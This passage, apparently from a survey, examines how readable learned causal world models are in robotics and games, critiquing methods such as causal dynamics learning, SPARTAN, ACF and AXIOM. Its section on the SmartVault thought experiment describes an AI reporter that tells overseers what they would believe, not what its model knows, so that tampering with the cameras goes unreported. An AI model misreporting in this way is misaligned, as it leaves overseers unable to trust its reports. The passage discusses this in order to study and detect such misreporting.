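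The experts rated the local models above 4 out of 5 for understanding and between 4 and 4.75 on three questions about trust, but gave no comparable ratings for the other condition. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their graphs match the agent's behavior in the recorded games, not that they recover its internal reasoning. They plan to let experts edit a graph and simulate how the policy would change. For a model-free agent, this will require a further step, such as retraining, because editing the graph doesn't change the network that chooses the actions.

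## Simulated robots: whether each variable really depends on few others

The strategy-game agents never used the graphs that people read to understand them. A robot can instead learn a graph and plan with it, so a person who reads the graph sees what the robot acts on. How readable the graph is depends partly on the world it describes. In the coffee robot's world and the taxi's, each variable has few parents. The joints of a running or swimming machine all pull on one another, so an accurate graph may have arrows between almost all the variables.

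### Deciding that an arrow is absent

Most learned world models are dense, meaning that they predict each variable from the action and all the current variables. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model may learn a coincidental link between the clock and door A, then mispredict the door at a time that never came up in training. The paper's method, causal dynamics learning, keeps only the dependencies needed for prediction. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) notes that the result is a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) adapted to reinforcement learning.

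To decide whether variable i is a parent of variable j, the method predicts j's next value twice, once from everything and once from everything except i. It then compares the two predictions over the recorded steps:

CMI(i → j) = average of ln [ p(x_j' | action, all variables) / p(x_j' | action, all variables except i) ].

This quantity is the conditional mutual information. If i adds nothing, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. The method draws an arrow only if the average reaches a threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per arrow is enough if the robot observes everything relevant, no variable repeats information held in others (as a hand position repeats the joint angles), and the next values are independent of one another given the present. This independence assumption is why a model could place a single coffee cup in two places.

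Their hardest test has a robot arm at a table with a cube it can move, a cube fixed to the table, a cube that drifts at random, and three drifting markers that it can't touch. Each of the state's 23 coordinates could depend on any of the 23 coordinates or on the action, so there are 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows. The learned graph classified 90.2% of them correctly. When the researchers moved the markers to unfamiliar positions, the dense models became much worse at predicting everything else. The causal model kept most of its accuracy, although one run that had learned a false arrow from a marker lost a little.

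The 90.2% overstates how well the method recovered the graph. Of the arrows the method drew, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. These figures imply that the true graph has about 135 arrows and that the method missed about 52 of them. A graph with no arrows would have scored about 76%. Wang and colleagues also chose the final threshold by comparing the results with the true graph, which a robot in an unknown world couldn't do.

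Many of the missing arrows ran from the fixed and drifting cubes to the arm and the movable cube. These cubes matter only in collisions, which were rare, and the test averages over every step. Suppose the fixed cube blocks the arm in one step out of 1,000, and knowing its position in that step makes the observed result about 150 times more probable. The natural log of 150 is about 5, so the average over all steps is about 5/1,000, or 0.005. This is below the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers used in some tasks, so the arrow is removed. A person reading the graph would conclude that the fixed cube can't stop the arm.

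Rewarding the robot for reaching situations where the dense prediction was more accurate than the graph's raised the share of real arrows found only slightly, from 59% with randomly chosen skills to 61%. *ELDEN* (2023) also rewards exploration, basing the reward on which objects affect one another in the current state.

Causal dynamics learning also removes variables from planning, such as the markers, and keeps only those that the robot can change and those that influence them. This gives an inspector a short list of what the robot can affect, according to the model. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the list can still be longer than a task requires, because it includes every variable the robot can change. The list can also be too short if the graph is missing the arrows from an obstacle.

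The total of 135 arrows suggests where the sparsity in this task comes from. Eight coordinates describe the hand, the gripper and the movable cube. If each depends on the action, on all eight, and on the six coordinates of the other two cubes, it has 15 parents, which makes 120 arrows. Each of the other 15 coordinates depends only on itself, adding 15 arrows for a total of exactly 135. On this reading, only the markers, which Wang and colleagues added as distractions, don't affect the hand, the gripper or the movable cube.

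Their appendix includes a task with no such distractions. Five blocks of different weights sit on a grid. Every block depends on every other, because a heavier block can push a lighter one and a light block against the edge stops a heavier one. Causal dynamics learning recovered this dependency graph perfectly, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no advantage over a dense model in this case.

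### Measuring the true dynamics

Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked how often standard robot tasks are sparse, using eight tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. These included a two-legged walker, a cheetah-like runner, a swimmer, and a cup that has to catch a ball on a string. They could differentiate the simulator's step function, so they didn't need to learn the arrows between variables.

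The derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each next variable and a column for each present one. Each entry gives the change in the next variable per unit of a very small change in the present one, with everything else held fixed. Suppose a pendulum's angle θ and speed ω change at each step by

θ' = θ + 0.1ω and ω' = ω − 0.1 sin θ.

The entry for the effect of speed on the next angle is always 0.1. The entry for the effect of angle on the next speed is −0.1 cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal and nonzero at every other angle. A nonzero entry in any state proves that there is an arrow, but a zero in one state doesn't prove that there is none. The arrow from angle to next speed would be absent only if the entry were zero in every state, because then changing the angle could never change the next speed.

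Pandaram and colleagues recorded a million steps per task and treated any entry smaller than 10^-12 as zero. This table shows how many state entries were zero in every recorded step:

| Task | State variables | State entries | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReacherHard | 4 | 16 | 3 (18.75%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 16 | 256 | 30 (11.72%) |
| CheetahRun | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| WalkerRun | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
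| BallInCup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| CartpoleBalance | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| FingerSpin | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| FingerTurnEasy | 6 | 36 | 0 |

Across all eight tasks, 67 of the 1,072 state entries and none of the 348 action entries were always zero. In CheetahRun, a variable has on average about 17 of 18 possible parents. This is unsurprising because the body's links are rigid, so a force on one joint accelerates the whole body within the same step.

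The zeros probably arise because some positions and angles don't affect how the robot moves. On flat ground, the runner's position along the track affects only its own next value, which removes 17 of the 18 arrows from that variable. The swimmer has two such position variables, each missing 15 arrows, for a total of 30. The reacher, a two-jointed arm, moves the same way whichever direction its shoulder points, which removes three of the four arrows from the shoulder angle. The same reasoning would predict three zeros for the cart in CartpoleBalance, but there are none, perhaps because its rail has ends. If this explanation is right, the missing arrows in CheetahRun show only that the distance the robot has run doesn't affect how it moves.

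### Contact

Many other entries were zero only some of the time. In BallInCup, more entries are zero when the string is slack than when it is taut or the ball is in the cup. In the finger tasks, the zeros disappear when the finger pushes the object and return when the object spins freely. In CheetahRun, the zeros change with the gait. These patterns usually last for several steps and then change abruptly. The tasks have local sparsity but little global sparsity, which would require each variable to depend on the same few others in every state.

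Pandaram and colleagues then trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers to predict the next state, and computed its Jacobian. Even with a looser cutoff of 10^-6 for counting an entry as zero, the network's Jacobian had far fewer zeros than the simulator's. Penalizing nonzero entries wherever the true entry was zero added zeros without making the predictions worse, but the total was still orders of magnitude too low. Penalizing all entries equally also added zeros, but it made the predictions worse.

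A smooth network rarely has a derivative of almost exactly zero, so part of the gap may consist of influences too weak to matter. The result is still a problem for inspection, because this network's Jacobian shows nearly every variable affecting every other, including a ball and a cup joined only by a slack string. Networks with similar prediction errors also had very different numbers of zeros, so the accuracy check can't be used to tell whether a network has learned which variables are unrelated.

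### Weak influences, trained agents and the choice of variables

The cutoff of 10^-12 is very low. If moving one part by a meter shifts another by a billionth of a meter at the next step, the effect still counts as an arrow. Pandaram and colleagues used only this cutoff for the true dynamics, so their counts don't show how many arrows are strong enough to interest a person.

A graph showing only strong influences could be much easier to read. Suppose a joint's next speed has 17 parents, all scaled to vary by about one unit, with entries of 0.5 for three of them and 0.01 for the other fourteen. Leaving out the fourteen weak parents would cause an error of 0.14 in one step if they all moved by one unit and pushed in the same direction. If the robot's motion shrinks any error by 10% per step, the accumulated error never exceeds 1.4. But if errors grow by 10% per step, as they might in a robot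 that is hard to balance, a single error is more than 100 times larger after 50 steps. The smaller graph would then be fairly good for predicting the next movement but poor for predicting whether the robot falls over.

Strength also depends on units. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians divides the entries in its column by about 57, so the variables need a common scale before anyone applies a cutoff. Averaging over steps can also hide brief, strong influences. An entry that is 1 during a collision in 1% of steps and 0 otherwise has the same average as one that is always 0.01, and causal dynamics learning missed arrows for such brief influences. A graph for inspection could show each influence's peak strength and how often it is active.

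The data came from agents that had already been trained. A wider range of states could show that an entry that seemed to be always zero is sometimes nonzero, but it could never do the reverse. More data can therefore only strengthen the case against global sparsity in these tasks. Local sparsity could turn out higher or lower, because a robot that is still learning may spend more time on the ground, or may hardly ever touch the object it is supposed to push.

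The choice of variables matters too. The simulator describes the reacher's second link by its angle relative to the first. If we instead measured both links' angles against the table, the next speeds would depend on the difference between the two angles, and all three zeros would disappear although the arm was the same. A change of variables can also create zeros. Suppose two equal carts joined by a damper have speeds that change by

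v₁' = 0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂ and v₂' = 0.1v₁ + 0.9v₂.

Each cart's speed depends on both carts' previous speeds, so it has two parents. If we instead describe the carts by their average speed and the difference between their speeds, the average stays constant and the difference shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step, so each variable has only itself as a parent. This graph is simpler, but predicting whether the first cart will hit a wall requires working out its speed from both variables. Pandaram and colleagues' result therefore applies to the simulator's usual coordinates and doesn't rule out a sparser description of the same robots.

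### A new graph at every step

If the arrows between variables change with contact, a model can use a different graph for each state. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) gives the example of two billiard balls, which need an arrow between them only when they are about to collide. A single graph for the whole game would have to connect every pair of balls.

SPARTAN is a transformer, a neural network that repeatedly updates its description of each object using information from the others. An ordinary transformer gives every other object some weight, and even a small weight can carry information. SPARTAN puts an on/off switch between each pair of objects. The probability that the switch from object j to object i is on depends on the current states of both. Information can also travel indirectly through a third object, because the network has several layers, so the model multiplies the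 layers' switch tables together:

paths = (A_L + I) · … · (A_2 + I) · (A_1 + I).

Here A_l has a 1 wherever a switch is on in layer l, and the identity matrix I lets each object keep its own information. Each entry in the product is the number of routes from one object to another. If an entry is zero, the first object can't affect the prediction for the second in this state. Training removes as many routes as possible while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected model. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same route count to trace which parts of a system each parameter affects.

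Lei and colleagues compared the learned graphs with the true ones by counting missing and extra arrows. In the traffic task, they compared the learned graphs with human labels, which they describe as subjective.

| Wrong arrows per graph | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with altered physics | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE (balls, ladders and cannons) | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
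| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

SPARTAN predicted about as well as the transformer despite using simpler graphs. The graph comparison gave the transformer an advantage, because the researchers turned its weights into arrows using the cutoff that best matched the true graphs. But each error count covers only a single step. At 1.17 wrong arrows per graph, a 50-step forecast in CREATE would contain almost 60 wrong arrows, and a reader wouldn't know which ones they were. The experiments tested prediction and adaptation to changed physics, but not an agent that plans with the graphs.

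When a graph changes with the state, an unfamiliar state may switch on the wrong arrow, which can't happen with a fixed graph. Wang and colleagues compared their fixed graph with an earlier method that picks one parent for each variable according to the state. In a task where objects change color, unfamiliar positions cut the earlier method's accuracy from 88.0% to 35.7%, while the fixed graph's stayed at 97.3%. Part of that gap comes from the earlier method's limit of one parent per variable, which SPARTAN doesn't have.

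*Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang et al., 2024) sorts states into a limited number of groups and learns one graph for each. In an earlier version of the work, *Quantized Local Independence Discovery for Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, each group stands for an event together with the dependencies that hold during it. For BallInCup, the method would ideally learn one graph for when the string is slack and another for when it is taut. A person could read both graphs, but would still have to find out what each group means and whether the model assigns states to the right group.

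*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that draws a separate graph for each action the robot is considering. In one example, a gripper faces a red block and a blue one. If it pushes the red block into the blue one, the graph has arrows from gripper to red and from red to blue. If it grasps the red block instead, the second arrow may disappear. The model estimates hidden properties such as mass and friction from what has already happened and keeps them fixed while comparing actions. An object with no incoming arrows under either action has the same predicted future under both, so a person could quickly see which objects the choice affects. However, a wrongly omitted arrow would make the model treat a real collision as impossible. The paper describes experiments to test these ideas but reports no results.

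They also prove that some comparisons between actions can't be checked against ordinary records. Suppose each of two pushes succeeds half the time. Switching from one to the other never does harm if they succeed in the same situations, but it turns every success into a failure if they succeed in opposite ones. The records fit both possibilities because they contain only one push per situation. In a simulator, researchers can copy the state and try both pushes, as Yang and colleagues plan to do.

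### What there is to read

An inspector can read a fixed graph once and, as far as it is correct, rely on its missing arrows in every state, whereas a missing arrow in a changing graph applies only to one moment. A model that produces a new graph for every step also produces more graphs the more it plans. In the color task, Wang and colleagues' planner compared 64 sequences of three actions in each round of its search, and it ran several rounds before each action. Such a model would produce 192 graphs per round.

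To predict what the robot will do in a state nobody has looked at, a person needs the rule that switches the arrows on and off. In the coffee robot's decision trees, a person can read that rule directly: rain and umbrella matter only if the robot is dry. In SPARTAN, the rule is inside the network. Whether there is an arrow between two billiard balls also depends on where both balls are, so the rule has to use the second ball's position even when the local graph leaves that ball out of the prediction.

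An inspector can test such a rule without reading it by moving the gripper toward a block a millimeter at a time, with everything else held fixed, and recording when the arrow appears. If it appears just before contact, the model has probably learned something like touching. If it appears ten centimeters away, or only when the block is red, the rule is wrong, even though every earlier graph looked sensible. Each test covers only one pair of objects and one line of approach, so the inspector has to choose which contacts matter most.

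## Agents that see only images: learning the variables themselves

All the agents so far started from variables that a person chose. Even the robot that learned its own arrows received coordinates for its arm and the cubes, and in *Pitfall!* a hand-built program identified the objects on the screen. A robot with a camera receives only pixels. A small 32 × 32 color image contains 3,072 numbers, and a graph over them would be no use to a reader. When the taxi moves one cell, dozens of pixels change together, and none of them represents the taxi's row.

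The agent therefore has to learn an encoder, usually a neural network, that turns each image into a short list of numbers, its latent state. It then learns how actions change those numbers. The meaning check, which we could mostly take for granted with hand-picked variables, is now the hardest of the four checks.

### Two descriptions that predict equally well

Suppose a camera watches a lamp whose brightness b and warmth w (how yellow the light is) drift at random. We measure each as a distance from its average, and they change by

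b' = 0.9b + noise and w' = 0.9w + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent, normally distributed and equally large. Now take two mixtures of them:

u = (b + w)/√2 and v = (b − w)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The transitions become u' = 0.9u + noise and v' = 0.9v + noise, and the new noise terms are again independent and equally large. The values of u and v determine b and w exactly, so an encoder that outputs the mixtures loses no information. Both models have two variables with one parent each, and they make identical predictions about every future image. But there is no everyday word for u, which is high when the lamp is bright and warm, or for v, which is high when it is bright and cold.

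Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix all of them together and leave their joint distribution unchanged. We can build one by stretching each variable until it is normally distributed, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. Training an encoder only on images therefore can't determine which set of variables produced them, however many images there are. An encoder that separates one set perfectly mixes up the other.

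The theorem rules out only methods that make no assumptions about the data or the model. It also concerns collections of separate images, and changes over time can sometimes distinguish between sets of variables that fit those images equally well. If the lamp's warmth returned to its average faster, with w' = 0.5w + noise, the first mixture would follow u' = 0.7u + 0.2v + noise. Each mixture would then need two parents, and a learner that prefers few arrows would choose brightness and warmth. The same preference can also select variables other than the ones people use. For the two carts joined by a damper, the average speed and the difference in speeds needed fewer arrows than the speeds of the two carts.

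Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions in existing methods were good enough in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images, such as shapes that vary in position, size and angle. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well models separated the true variables. Much of the rest came from settings and from the random numbers used to start training. Settings that had worked on one set of images beat randomly chosen settings on another only 59.3% of the time. The scores a model receives during training were nearly unrelated to how well it had separated the variables, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

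Even with labels, the result can depend on how separation is measured. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, found that the different measures don't always agree.

### Separating variables by what the actions change

An agent knows which action it took before each change, information that a collection of images lacks. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) use this information to find variables that the agent can control separately. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing.

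They explain it with a lamp that has one switch for power and another for warm or cold light. Suppose the lamp is off and set to warm. If nobody touches it, it comes on by itself with probability 0.05 and changes to cold with probability 0.1. Pressing a switch changes that switch's property with probability 0.95 and leaves the other to chance. For each possible next state, we can divide its probability after a press by its probability after doing nothing:

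| Next state | Power switch ÷ nothing | Color switch ÷ nothing |
|---|---|---|
| on, warm | 19 | 0.056 |
| on, cold | 19 | 9.5 |
| off, warm | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| off, cold | 0.053 | 9.5 |

The first column of ratios depends only on whether the lamp is on, and the second only on its color. The variable that the switch doesn't affect has the same probability in both cases, so that probability cancels. The ratio is also the same whether we compute it from the lamp's true state or from an image of the lamp, because the correction for converting between them cancels too. An agent can therefore estimate these ratios from pixels without knowing the variables.

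The ratios rule out the rotated mixtures. If the first lamp had a dial that raised only its brightness, turning the dial would raise both u and v. A learner that looks for variables affected by one action at a time would prefer brightness to either mixture. But this depends on the agent's controls. If one dial made the lamp brighter and warmer and another made it brighter and colder, the same learner would choose u and v. These variables would correctly describe what the agent can control separately, but a person would still have trouble interpreting them.

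ACF's encoder turns an image into a few latent variables. A second network gives each possible next value of each latent variable a score, and the scores add up:

P(z'|z,a) is proportional to exp( Σ over i of E_i(z_i', a, z) ).

Adding scores in the exponent is the same as multiplying one term per variable, as in any factored model. The networks are trained on three main tasks: predicting which action led from one image to the next, picking the true next state out of a batch, and distinguishing changes caused by one action from those caused by other actions, with doing nothing as the baseline. They learn the ratios from the third task.

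Each score E_i takes the whole present state z as input, not just a few parent variables, so ACF learns what the variables are but not which ones depend on which. Getting a readable dependency graph would require running a method such as causal dynamics learning on the learned variables.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this approach finds the true variables if every variable has an action that changes it in a way that differs from its natural behavior, each image shows the complete state, and each action affects only one variable in the learned model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the third training task encourages the last condition. The theorem also assumes continuous variables, whereas a taxi's row has five values. Even when the theorem applies, the approach identifies the variables only up to their order and a rescaling of each one. For example, the taxi's row might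 be the fourth latent variable, with its values in reverse order and unevenly spaced.

### Matching the learned variables to the true ones

The researchers tested ACF on 32 × 32 images from several small worlds, using 150,000 recorded steps for each. The worlds included the taxi task; FourRooms, where an agent walks and turns in a building with four rooms; and DoorKey, where it has to pick up a key and open a door. Because the worlds are simulations, the true state behind every image was available.

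To match the variables, they trained a small network for each pair of latent and true variables to predict the true one from the latent one. They scored each network by R², the share of the true variable's variation that it explains. The scores form a table with a row for each latent variable and a column for each true one. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs rows with columns to maximize the total score. Two averages summarize the result. The first averages each latent variable's score for its partner, and the second averages its highest score for any other true variable. Ideally, the first would be 1 and, if the true variables were unrelated, the second would be 0.

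For comparison, the mixtures in the rotated lamp example would score 0.5 on both averages, because half of the variation in brightness can be predicted from u and half from v, and the same is true of warmth.

ACF separated the variables better than the three methods it was compared with, but in DoorKey it scored only 0.57 for partners and 0.25 for the best other variable. Part of the shortfall comes from the door, which stays in the same place throughout each episode. Because no action moves the door, ACF doesn't recover its vertical position, although the agent has to know where the door is to open it. A rival method that looks for a graph with few arrows between variables partly recovered such facts. It did poorly in FourRooms because it assumes one fixed graph, while the effect of walking forward in that environment depends on which way the agent faces.

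The comparison with doing nothing may also matter less than the lamp example suggests. Removing the third training task in DoorKey lowered the partner score from 0.57 to 0.51, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.08 over five runs. Removing the task of picking out the next state lowered it to 0.20. In the taxi task, a move with the passenger aboard changes the positions of both the taxi and the passenger, so the assumption that each action affects one variable fails there too.

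All of these scores need the true values, and an inspector who had those for every image would already have a good set of variables. An inspector can instead look at images grouped by the value of one latent variable, which the researchers also show. In DoorKey, these groups show that one variable goes with the agent's position and another with the key. This method needs no labels, and a variable that mixes two properties should be noticeable because both would change at once. It doesn't work for properties that are hard to see, such as weight, and it doesn't reveal when the encoder has left out a variable, such as the door's position.

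Another option is to use labels during training. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned causal graph to existing image-based models and, where a simulator can supply the true state, trains the latent variables to match it. Ding and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the next image after a change to an object's position or speed. In a simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity, one model ranked the correct image first among the candidates 41% of the time, up from 11%. They also prove that their method recovers the true graph, but only if the latent variables match the labels exactly. When labels are used, the names on the arrows come from them, as they did for the coffee robot.

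### Models built from objects

Much research limits the choice of variables by assuming that a scene consists of objects. The encoder fills a fixed number of slots, each describing one object. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one such model, FIOC-WM, which groups the outputs of a vision network already trained on many other images into slots. It divides each slot into a part that must stay the same from frame to frame, such as color and shape, and a part that can change, such as position and speed. Like SPARTAN, it uses a graph that changes at every step to represent which objects are affecting each other.

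The agent uses this graph to plan. One level of its policy chooses which interaction should happen next, and another finds the movements that produce it. To put a kettle on a stove, the first level might choose contact between arm and kettle, then between kettle and stovetop. A person could follow such a plan without knowing what any number in the slots means, as long as the slots represent the kettle and the stovetop.

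On a set of household tasks for a simulated robot arm, the agent succeeded 81% of the time. Its success rate dropped to 63% when the researchers replaced the changing graph with one that connected every pair of objects, and to 77% without the division into fixed and changing parts. On these tasks, the sparser graph also helped the agent act. When the agent had to combine skills in new ways, it succeeded in 81% of pushing and switching tasks, compared with 73% for an object-based agent without a world model, the best rival whose figure is legible in the same comparison. With new combinations of object properties, however, a model without objects did slightly better on pushing and switching, at 95% to the agent's 91%.

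The researchers tested what each of a slot's two parts contained by fitting a linear formula to predict the true colors, shapes, positions and speeds from that part. They did this in a simple world of colored shapes, where those values were available. The model also relies on the pretrained system to find objects, and what it learned about interactions applies mainly to kinds of object in its training data.

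*AXIOM* (2025) builds in much more. Its agent uses no neural networks and learns simple video games from their pixels with four linked components. The first represents the image as a set of colored blobs, each with a position, a color and a size. The second sorts the blobs into types by color and shape. The third is a library of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, that all objects share. The fourth selects a motion for each object from its type, the action, and the type and distance of the nearest other object. When nothing in a component fits what the agent has just seen, the component adds a new entry. Every 500 frames, the agent merges entries of the fourth component where this doesn't make its predictions worse.

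Locatello and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the design assumes a structure for the variables. The designers fixed which numbers describe position and which describe color, so the encoder can't output a mixture of horizontal position and color. Like the coffee robot's decision trees, the motion library has a simple rule for each set of circumstances.

The researchers compared the agent with two leading neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games with 10,000 steps of play each. Its average score was the highest in six games, level with the better rival's in two, and the lowest in two, Cross and Drive, although the researchers write that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game. In one of its best games, it scored 190, while its rivals scored −26 and −21. Its models had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, while BBF had 6.5 million and DreamerV3 had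 420 million.

Even 300,000 numbers are too many to read one by one, but a person can plot them. For a game where the player has to hit a ball, the researchers plotted where the agent expected to gain or lose points. A cluster of expected losses lay along the bottom of the screen, where the ball goes when the player misses it. An inspector could compare such a map with the rules of the game.

The agent also passes a version of the edit test that the StarCraft II graphs failed, because a person's change to one named part of its model had a predictable effect on what it did. Halfway through a game, the researchers changed the colors of all the objects. The agent treated them as new types and had to relearn their behavior, so its score dropped for a while. When the researchers set the model to recognize objects by shape alone, the score recovered.

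The games suited this design because each object was a single-colored shape on a plain background. *AXIOM* lists the hand-made assumptions as its main limitation. *World Models* (2026), a survey, rates object-based models as more interpretable than others but points out that the computation needed to model every pair grows with the square of the number of objects. Five objects form 20 pairs, counting each direction separately, and fifty form 2,450. The survey also notes that such models assume the scene divides cleanly into separate things. This assumption fails when, for example, a robot spills a cup of coffee.

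These projects seldom measure how readable their models are. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) observes that work on object-based models mostly aims at better prediction, planning or generalization. Neither the FIOC-WM paper nor the AXIOM paper reports a test of whether people could use the model to predict what the agent would do.

### A proposal for readable networks in open-ended worlds

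AXIOM's components were chosen to suit one family of games. An agent that keeps meeting new kinds of situation would need more general components. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) proposes a restricted class of Bayesian networks for this purpose. Without a restriction, searching for the right network structure would be impractical, because even ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 directed graphs without loops.

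The proposal builds models from two kinds of block. One is an MDP whose state the agent sees only indirectly, which handles variables with a limited set of values. The other handles continuous quantities with a set of simple linear motions and a switch between them. A pool ball, for example, follows one equation in the middle of the table and another when it hits a cushion, and its position determines when the switch happens. The agent can stack these blocks in layers, with slower and more abstract variables at the top. It can also give each layer several variables, such as an object's position and color. Da Costa argues that these networks would be readable because they have few arrows and the arrows represent causes.

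This short position paper has no experiments. It cites earlier work in which networks of this class modelled video and sound and planned from pixels. It leaves open how far the approach scales and how well it can represent real interactions between an agent and its surroundings. According to the paper, existing switching models also can't represent some kinds of noise, such as gusts of wind whose strength depends on earlier gusts.

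AXIOM, published by the same company eight months later, can be seen as a partial test of the idea. It uses switched linear motions and adds new ones as needed, but people fixed how its four components fit together. The agent doesn't search for its own layers or invent new kinds of variable, which are the parts of the proposal that would make it open-ended. The claim that people could read the resulting networks is also untested. Having few arrows would help, but the lamp's mixtures show that a network can have one arrow per variable and still describe the world in terms nobody uses.

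### The vault and the two reporters

Unlike a simulator, whose labels are always right, people who label a real robot's images can make mistakes, and a system trained on their labels may learn the mistakes along with the concepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this problem through a thought experiment called the SmartVault in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

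Christiano and colleagues describe a machine that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and equipment. The machine searches through many sequences of actions and predicts the video that the cameras would record after each one. People approve a sequence if the diamond looks safe at the end. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the diamond would still look safe in the predicted video. To predict that video accurately, the machine may need to represent the thief and the picture. If it does, its latent state contains the information that people are missing. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a reporter, an extra network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

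They model both the person and the machine as Bayesian networks. The person's network has variables such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "a thief has entered", with arrows to what the cameras show. The machine's network predicts the same video, but its other variables may be entirely different, such as the positions of tiny pieces of matter or something for which people have no concept. No single variable in the machine's network has to correspond to the diamond, just as neither u nor v corresponds to the lamp's brightness.

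People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check. At least two kinds of reporter do well on these. A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the machine's variables and reports that. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
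|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no diamond | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | diamond | no | yes |

The first two cases can't distinguish the reporters, and neither could thousands more like them. The third case could, but only if it were labelled correctly, and the labellers see a diamond. Suppose a training set of 10,000 includes 20 such cases labelled "yes". The human simulator then matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,980, so training favors the wrong reporter.

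The small networks that matched ACF's latent variables to the true ones were simple reporters. They could be trusted because their labels came from the simulator rather than from someone looking at the images. An object-based model would not solve the problem by itself either. AXIOM's blobs represent what is visible, so a good enough picture of the diamond would produce the same blob as the diamond. A person could read that variable easily and still draw the wrong conclusion.

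Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favor the direct translator, and for each they look for a possible world in which it fails. One way is to have better-informed people write the labels, perhaps with help from other AI systems. These people are fooled less often, but a human simulator can learn to predict their answers too, and it still gives the wrong answer whenever the machine has information that they miss.

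Other proposals penalize properties a human simulator might have. If simulating a person takes a larger network than translating does, training could favor small reporters. But translation becomes more complicated as the machine's model moves further from ours, while the person to be simulated stays the same, so the simulator may eventually be smaller. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. Training could also penalize reporters that rely on the predicted video, since a human simulator needs to know what the person would see. But a reporter might reconstruct the video from variables the machine computes earlier.

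These counterexamples show that each proposal could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely. The likelihood depends largely on how much the variables of real systems differ from ours. If a trained network happens to have a variable close to "the diamond is in the vault", the translation is short and a simple penalty may be enough. The Center looks for methods that work even in the worst case because inspectors may find it hard to tell how close a system's variables are to their own when the system knows more than they do.

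In early 2022 the Center held a contest for new proposals and gave prizes to 32 of the 197 it received, but none of them solved the problem. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the problem into an experiment with language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. A model predicts several measurements of an outcome, and a detector has to distinguish good measurements that reflect a good outcome from those that result from tampering. On most of their four datasets, the detectors beat simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance.

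The general problem is still open, and the Center now approaches it indirectly, by looking for mathematical explanations of how a network produces its outputs. It does this partly in the hope of detecting when a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause, such as when a video shows a diamond because the camera is filming a picture of one. In a November 2025 progress update, Eric Neyman described a more specific goal: to estimate a network's average output from its weights more accurately than by running it on random inputs for the same computing time. The networks in this work are still very small. In January 2026 the Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to researchers who want to explain a network completely.

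## World models written as programs

An agent that learns from images has to find its own variables, and people then have to work out what those variables mean. Some researchers instead write the transition model as text, using objects and variables that people have already named. Planning researchers have long written such models as rules. More recently, several groups have had a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text, including code) write them as programs.

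### From a rule to a network

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes an action by a precondition and its effects, and a later version, PPDDL, adds probabilities. In plain English, such a rule for the coffee robot's delivery action would be: if the robot is in the office and has coffee, then

- with probability 0.8, the user has coffee and the robot doesn't;
- with probability 0.1, the robot doesn't have coffee;
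- with probability 0.1, nothing changes.

A computer can mechanically turn this rule into a dynamic Bayesian network. It starts with the network for an action that does nothing, in which each variable has one arrow from its own earlier value. The rule can change two variables, "the user has coffee" and "the robot has coffee". Its condition contains "in the office" and "the robot has coffee", so the computer draws arrows from these to the two variables the rule can change. It then adds a variable for the outcome and draws arrows from it to the same two variables. The outcome is "delivered", "spilled" or "kept", with the probabilities given in the rule.

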